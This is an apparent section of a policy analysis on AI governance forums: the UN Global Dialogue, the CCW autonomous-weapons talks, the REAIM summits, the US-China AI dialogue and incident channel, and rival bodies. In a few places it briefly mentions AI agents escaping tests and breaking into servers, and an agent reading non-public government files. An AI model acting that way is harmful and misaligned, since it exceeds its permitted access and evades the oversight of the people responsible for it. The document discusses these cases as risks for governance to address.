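All five signs also apply only to a body that had legitimacy to lose. The vote on the Panel in February 2026 suggests that the American government never accepted the UN's right to govern AI, while the 117 governments that voted in favour were at least willing to let the Panel begin work. Neither attitude can be a reaction to failure. Researchers will need later evidence from the same governments, such as who they send to New York in May 2027 and whether they report incidents that embarrass their own companies.

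The resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider both bodies during the review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027. Although the Dialogue is supposed to meet annually, the Assembly has fixed only the 2026 and 2027 sessions, and participants in the Brookings discussion understood its mandate to cover just one more. Members could let it end, but renewing it would demand little of them, so renewal would be weak evidence that they still believed in it. US support for renewal would be stronger evidence, because the United States would have to reverse a position it has defended since 2025.

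## Talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons have run much longer than the UN's Global Dialogue and have a clearer security purpose. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. That November, the members agreed only to keep working for two more years.

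### The weapons and the Convention

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone switches it on, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by remote control is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, such as older naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. AI lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target, including people, but can make its behaviour harder to predict.

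The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own.

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in five protocols, and each member chooses which to accept. The 128 parties make up about two-thirds of the world's states and include all five permanent members of the Security Council, but not Iran or North Korea. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had put them into regular use. The most recent protocol, adopted in 2003, covers unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

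### From informal talks to an agreed text

After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, open to any party. The UN cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because parties had not paid their dues. Brazil owed the most, but it later helped lead the campaign for a treaty, so the debt was probably not a protest against the talks.

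In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They were easy to accept because they were not binding and let each government decide what compliance required.

The experts could not agree on a more detailed report in 2021. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, resistance from delegations, especially India's and Cuba's, forced the chair to issue the draft as his own summary. That left the review conference later that year with little to build on.

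In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report by consensus in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this was far from a negotiation. But the mandate gave the experts something to draft, and the Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

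The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A narrow definition could exempt most real weapons. For example, a government might argue that a system falls outside the definition because a person confirms each target, even if that person has only a few seconds to do so.

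In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, more than 70 did by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. The experts were able to adopt their final report by consensus in early September, but the consensus rule affected its content. Magnus Løvold, who reported on the talks for the pro-treaty group Lex International, thought that the United States and Russia had greatly weakened the report.

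### The Seventh Review Conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the November 2026 review conference to launch 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 30 days over 2027 and 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

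The conference began with a dispute about procedure, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Procedural disagreements also kept the parties from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols, which members had accepted long ago. Nakamitsu said this was particularly disappointing when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

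*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone 90 minutes later. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

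The group of experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The minority gave up almost nothing, because any member can block both the text and its legal status.

Losing the word "protocol" was probably a bigger concession than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which Løvold treats as a serious defeat. The verb may matter less than he suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that treaty five years later. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, whereas the CCW's new mandate leaves the legal form open.

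Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, and Nakamitsu both called the decision a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said states had missed an opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The verdicts differ partly because Thöni compared the outcome with ten years of talks that had produced no plan for an instrument, while the ICRC compared it with the treaty it wants.

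### What governments want

About 100 countries support binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 midway through the conference. Few of these countries are leading developers of such weapons. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

China is a partial exception. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban, but only on weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond what humans expected. Such a ban would probably affect almost nothing China is developing. France and Germany, which also have advanced arms industries, have supported a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate others.

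The United States is the most important supporter of non-binding rules. In 2022 it proposed principles and good practices with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to documents collected by Reaching Critical Will. That same year, Argentina, the Philippines and eight others proposed a roadmap to a new protocol.

Russia and Israel have long argued that existing law is enough, and India has called a binding treaty premature. This position is hard to separate from the American one, because the United States also stresses existing law and Russia has indicated that it could accept voluntary guidelines. The difference hardly mattered in November 2026, since Russia and the United States both resisted a mandate for binding rules.

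Nuclear disarmament has stalled largely because the United States and Russia want incompatible things. On autonomous weapons, the two rivals mostly agree, and both prefer to keep their freedom of action. A smaller meeting of the main military powers would be unlikely to produce a treaty either.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

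| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Completion of the CCW text "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | An advance to negotiations in the CCW |

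The number of supporters barely changed as the requests became more demanding, which suggests firm support. The United States changed sides after President Trump returned to office, as it did on other UN work on AI, so its vote is weak evidence about the CCW's performance. The other three opponents in 2026 were Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

These votes are weak evidence of forum shifting. The consultations of May 2025 took the subject to New York, where states outside the CCW could join. But in the resolutions of 2025 and 2026, states asked the CCW to do the work. If most governments had stopped believing the CCW had the right to handle the subject, they would more likely have asked for a conference elsewhere.

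Some members had warned that this belief depended on results. In October 2026 Belgium said that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats. Pakistan told the review conference that the decision would determine the Convention's credibility. Both statements fit the erosion argument closely, but the governments were also putting pressure on the opponents, so what the two governments do in 2027 will be better evidence.

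Opinion polls so far provide little evidence about the legitimacy of the body holding the talks. In a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international agreement to control AI weapons, but people can want a treaty without having any view of the body that failed to produce one.

### Summits on responsible military AI

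Governments also discuss military AI at a separate series of summits, called REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The summits cover much more than autonomous weapons, including software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to commanders. The host circulates a non-binding document, and each government decides whether to sign it, with no requirement for consensus.

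About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a list of 20 principles. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and risk assessments and testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

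This record suggests that the consensus rule is not the only cause of the failures in Geneva. At the summits no government could block the others, and signing created no legal duty, yet both leading AI powers declined to sign and total support fell by about two-fifths. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries do not.

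The fall doesn't show that the summits lost legitimacy by failing, since the texts differed from year to year and relations between the United States and its allies were tense at the time. The summits give governments somewhere to talk about military AI outside the CCW, but most of the states that want a treaty have not treated them as a substitute for one.

### Whether to leave the Convention

After the review conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as earlier coalitions did with landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had already accused some governments of "weaponizing" consensus against progress. Campaigners have made the loudest calls to leave the CCW, while most governments that want a treaty had put their effort into it until November.

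A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, which strengthens the case for leaving. Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then refused to join. The consensus rule therefore allowed it to block rules that would have bound only other countries. It may have done so because it expected even a treaty among others to put pressure on it, or simply because blocking had so little downside.

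The usual objection is that a treaty without the main producers would not bind the countries that matter most. This objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines, because giving up autonomous drones does not protect a country from a neighbour's. Governments near Russia are also unlikely to join, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone that can finish an attack alone valuable in a war like Ukraine's.

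A treaty negotiated in either forum would be difficult to verify and enforce, even if Russia and the United States signed it. Inspectors can count mines or missiles, but two drones with the same hardware may run different software, and an army could switch one from remote control to autonomous operation with an update.

Members of a treaty among willing states could still refuse to export autonomous weapons or their components, which might slow the spread of these weapons to armed groups and criminal organisations. The UN human rights office has raised this danger. Members could also agree on what human control requires, and companies or armies elsewhere might adopt that standard. These benefits are plausible but smaller than protection from the most heavily armed states would be.

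Keeping the producers in the talks is useful only if they might eventually accept limits. The ban on blinding lasers shows that the CCW can restrain major powers before a weapon spreads, though armies had much less use for those lasers than they have for autonomous drones. Leaving the CCW could also make partial limits harder to agree later. In 2011, many of the roughly 100 states that had signed a full ban on cluster munitions helped defeat a weaker CCW protocol, which the United States supported, because they thought it would undermine the ban.

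States could negotiate outside the Convention while remaining members, or they could seek a new protocol within it. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol, open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and by August 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some of those 66 might not support a conference that the United States and Russia opposed.

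An Article 8 conference might not avoid the veto, however. The Convention requires governments to adopt new protocols "in the same manner" as the Convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and insist on consensus again. Supporters would then have to outvote them and defend the result as a valid protocol, or take the text to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban.

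## Small groups, bilateral talks and rival bodies for AI

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want to negotiate it outside the CCW because a few military powers can block it there. On AI in general, the powerful states are themselves making separate arrangements. By December 2026 the United States and China had their own dialogue, a group of mostly rich countries was testing AI models together, and China had launched an organisation with 29 countries.

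Forum shifting is one sign of eroding legitimacy, but governments work in small groups for many reasons. These arrangements would suggest lost legitimacy if governments had first given the work to a universal forum and then moved it because of poor results. They may instead reflect a sensible division of work. For example, two governments can exchange a confidential warning about a dangerous model within minutes, which would be impossible at a conference of 3,000 people.

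### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The mismatch was probably only partial, since the White House also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Malay Mail (2026) reports that little further cooperation followed.

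US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade talks held just before Xi visited Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After the visit, the two governments issued separate written statements, which both mentioned a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

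The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so its fact sheet refers to an "SI Dialogue" and "SI incidents". The term covers today's AI systems as well as hypothetical ones that outperform people at everything. According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the term, but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" when reporting the next meeting.

The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These gaps matter because a government may not want to send a warning. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into servers in China. Washington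 would want Beijing to know it was an accident, not an attack. But the warning would also reveal what the agent can do, so without an agreed threshold, officials could decide the incident was not serious enough to report.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

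The firmest commitments are the September ones, which both governments put in writing.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements, September | Who attends, and whether it covers chip exports |
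| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | Which models, and which dangers |
| AI to stay under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | What control requires |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent on television, 20 November | Which decisions, how much involvement, how to check |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump at a press conference, 20 November | Content and timetable |

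In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take part in every strike by an autonomous drone, while the second would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same month, so it probably means the second version.

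The understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems. Anyone accusing either government of violating the understanding could cite only Bessent's account.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that it was still due. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but a conversation between presidents does not replace experts comparing test results. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

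### Whether the dialogue draws work away from the UN

The US-China dialogue takes over little of the UN's existing work. The two countries first held talks on AI in 2024, more than a year before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, so they cannot have been reacting to its record. Bessent's understanding covers only military AI, which the Assembly excluded from the Global Dialogue.

The two governments also differ on what their talks mean for the UN. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As at the Security Council, his objection was not about how well UN forums had performed. China still supports a larger UN role, so its participation in the bilateral talks doesn't suggest that it has lost faith in the UN either.

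The incident channel is the part of the bilateral talks between the United States and China most likely to compete with a universal forum. At the Security Council in September, all four outside briefers asked for better reporting of AI incidents. If the two countries report incidents only to each other, other affected governments will not benefit. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government website. The incident harmed neither the United States nor China, and a channel between them would not have warned Australia.

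A smaller meeting doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time during the same trip, with no smaller states there to object, and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) includes the argument that three-way negotiations would be unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The same difficulty could arise with AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. China may be reluctant to accept limits that would preserve that lead.

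### A network for testing models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They renamed it in December 2025. The United Kingdom coordinates its work.

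Members have jointly tested models in several languages and have tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They did this mainly to improve the tests, not to rank the models. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and two laboratories may get different results from the same test if they set it up differently. Governments need to solve such problems before they can agree on a safety threshold, because otherwise each could choose the test that its own companies pass.

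The Network's legitimacy rests mainly on expertise. Nobody expects a vote on whether a test is valid, and the members cannot oblige anyone to use their methods, so the Network needs universal membership less than a rule-making body would. But China's absence matters, because its companies make some of the most capable models outside the United States. If Bessent's exchange of testing practice goes ahead, American experts will be developing methods with China and, separately, with their allies, and the two sets of results may not be comparable.

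The Network's members began this work before the UN had a forum for it, and the UN's Scientific Panel summarises research without testing models itself, so the Network isn't evidence that governments have abandoned the UN on this subject. Its change of name shows that a small group can also drift from its original purpose. The members removed the word "safety" while the American government was playing the subject down, much as the AI summits had moved away from catastrophic risk.

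### China's organisation

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That is about 15% of the UN's membership. China has promoted the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

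China's organisation is a closer rival to the Global Dialogue than the talks with Washington are. Governments that made submissions to the Dialogue put capacity-building first, and the organisation offers much the same thing. It may also be able to deliver more, because China can supply models, training and equipment, while the Dialogue meets for only two days a year and has no money of its own to distribute. If the organisation succeeds, poorer countries will have less reason to send ministers to the Dialogue, even if they still think the UN has a better claim to govern AI.

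Countries that join may just want the benefits. Their membership would be better evidence of legitimacy if they accepted a decision against their interests or brought the organisation a dispute with China. The absence of Western democracies is equally ambiguous. They stayed out before the organisation had a record to judge, most likely because China leads it. Brewer's observation about the Warsaw Treaty Organization may apply here, since people tend to give little weight to a body's approval when they see one country dominating that body.

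Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip export controls, or of a regime that would favour a few top models over open ones, which anyone can download and run. A limit that the United States considers a safety precaution may look to Pakistan like an attempt to keep poorer countries dependent, and a body built around access would find it hard to adopt such a limit.

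### Earlier proposals for AI institutions

Researchers were debating how to divide this work before most of these bodies existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single central organisation with a collection of separate ones. A central body can have more political weight, and a poor country can follow one negotiation more easily than twenty. But a central body can be slow and brittle, and it may have to choose between wide membership and demanding rules. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that being locked into a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. The Conference on Disarmament is an example of that danger.

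*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, separated four functions, each with its own institution: building scientific consensus, setting standards and monitoring compliance, spreading access to the technology, and carrying out safety research. Governments have since created something close to parts of three of these. The UN Panel summarises the science, China's organisation promises access, and the Network does a little safety research. No international body monitors whether developers of advanced AI comply with common standards, which is the function that would constrain powerful states most and that a security agreement would need most.

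Also in 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation to certify countries that properly regulate the AI developers on their territory. To persuade reluctant states to join, members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them chips. These measures resemble the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but would be hard to use against the United States or China.

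*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, looks for lessons in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, and stresses verification, incentives to take part and the ability to adapt to new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, one of its cases, also combines wide membership with a smaller body. All its members, about 180 states, meet in a General Conference, while a board of 35, which always includes the states most advanced in nuclear technology, oversees inspections. The board can decide by vote, so no single member could block its June 2025 finding that Iran was in breach of its obligations, which passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The finding did not resolve the dispute.

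### Matching the group to the task

Choosing between universal participation and a focused group is easier for a single task than for AI as a whole. The choice depends on whose refusal would defeat the goal and who bears the consequences.

| Task | States that must take part | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the most powerful models | The United States and China at present | Bilateral talks, with room for later entrants |
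| Warnings about incidents | The developer's country and any country at risk | A fast confidential channel that more states can join |
| Reliable tests | States with technical expertise | A network of experts that publishes its methods |
| Laws against using AI to make biological weapons | All, since a group could work from any country | A universal agreement or a Security Council resolution |
| Access to AI and training | Countries that need help and those able to give it | A universal forum, with funding |

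A universal forum that tried to do all five would probably spend most of its time on access, because most of its members want that. The AI summits have moved in this direction. A small group with the same five tasks would lack the members it needs to stop a biological attack planned elsewhere, and would have little authority over countries it had never consulted.

A summit could keep both kinds of work by holding an open meeting on access and benefits and a restricted one on extreme risks. The host would then not need to choose between 88 signatures and a demanding text. This could still fail if the restricted group made every important decision and the other participants could only endorse them. The restricted group could reduce that risk, without much delay, by publishing its criteria for entry and reporting back to the wider group.

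The Asia Society expects something similar from the dialogue between the United States and China. Its *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* predicts that a process of at least one to two years would produce a set of technical and political channels rather than a single treaty. The process would start with narrow measures on dangers that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The prediction is plausible, since neither government has shown any sign of wanting a treaty. A universal forum would still have useful work to do, because both dangers can come from countries outside the dialogue.

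### Four differences from earlier cases

The argument that AI forums will erode as older ones did starts with officials presenting a universal forum as the world's answer to a danger. The few states that control the danger disagree, so the forum adopts texts that change nothing, and governments with urgent business go elsewhere. Then a crisis makes the failure obvious. The League of Nations reached that point in 1936. The Conference on Disarmament has so far avoided such a crisis and stayed open with little to do. But AI differs from these cases in ways that could make erosion either more or less likely.

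Very few states are currently indispensable to an AI agreement. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, whereas nine states have nuclear weapons. Two governments can negotiate faster than nine, and a universal forum could extend their deal to others, as happened with chemical weapons. But if the two fail to agree, the forum cannot make up for it, as the UN Atomic Energy Commission found in 1946. Having so few indispensable states therefore raises the risk that the forum's legitimacy will erode for as long as Washington and Beijing disagree, and would lower it if they reached a deal. The number of such states may grow, because open models and cheaper chips could give more of them a dangerous capability.

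Private companies develop the most advanced AI, while governments ordered and owned nuclear weapons from the start. Companies can therefore act without waiting for a treaty. On 3 December 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised the American government that they would have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027 and hire an external auditor by the end of December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House's account of these commitments. No Chinese developer was among the companies.

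This difference probably lowers the risk that people will blame a UN forum for an AI disaster, because a named company would be a more obvious culprit. Critics of the UN climate convention similarly tended to blame polluting industries. But the difference doesn't make the forum more effective, because governments could agree fully and still fail if they could not see what was happening inside a company's data centre. People might then conclude that the forum was not at fault but still useless, as Aron did about the UN.

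The speed of change raises the risk more clearly than anything else. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, as the UN Panel reported, it will grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years. The CCW has just given itself two years to draft an instrument, and the Asia Society's upper estimate for the bilateral talks is also two years. The scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban had twenty years, and the physics of an explosion did not change while they worked. An AI forum could agree on a sensible rule and find that it no longer fitted the systems in use. New forums also have no established goodwill to rely on while they catch up.

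AI changes fast, but governments may revise their positions on it quickly too, which can help. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. A forum that is already meeting when governments change their minds can be useful. But governments could reverse themselves just as fast, and Trump has not yet explained what the guardrails are.

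The last difference is that the mandates are modest. The League's members promised to defend one another, and the UN Charter gave the Security Council primary responsibility for peace. The General Assembly asked the Global Dialogue only to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Governments have little reason to feel betrayed if it does no more than that, so sudden disillusionment is less likely, though officials raise the risk when they make grander claims about the Dialogue. A slower decline becomes more likely, in which ministers stop coming because nothing depends on their presence.

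These differences suggest that an AI forum is less likely than the League to lose its standing through a broken promise, and more likely to become irrelevant before it gains much standing.

### The case of the excluded states

Some countries outside the small groups host computing power, which gives their governments a good reply to the argument that only two countries matter. The American rules of November 2026 cover data centres in third countries, where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. Washington needs these rules because location matters, and it needs cooperation from the host countries, or at least from the companies operating there, to enforce them. But Trump has said that he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he does this, other countries will have less leverage over time.

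Excluded states also suffer the harm. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory can damage a hospital in Kenya as easily as one in Ohio, and a country with few security experts will take longer to recover. Buchanan and Keohane would not give every affected state a veto, but they ask whether outsiders have enough information to judge and challenge a body, and a bilateral channel with no published rules does not give outsiders that information.

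The most practical objection is that these states may refuse to follow rules they did not help to write. If Washington and Beijing agreed that certain models were too dangerous to release, they would need other governments to stop people from hosting copies. A single country that refused could keep an open model available to everyone. Pakistan's statement to the Security Council suggests how a country would justify refusing, and Pakistan has already held out for more than 15 years in the Conference on Disarmament.

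The excluded states' objection is weak if the United States and China restrain only their own laboratories, as it would be against a pact to destroy warheads. Hosting data centres also gives a state less leverage than it seems to while American companies design most of the advanced chips inside them. The objection is strongest when the small group denies the excluded states technology, asks them to enforce its rules or withholds information about a danger they face.

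The United States and China could include other governments without giving all 193 a say in every alert. They could warn any country directly at risk and later send the Global Dialogue a summary with the sensitive details removed. They would give up little by doing this, but Kratsios's objection to any drift towards global governance suggests that Washington might still refuse.
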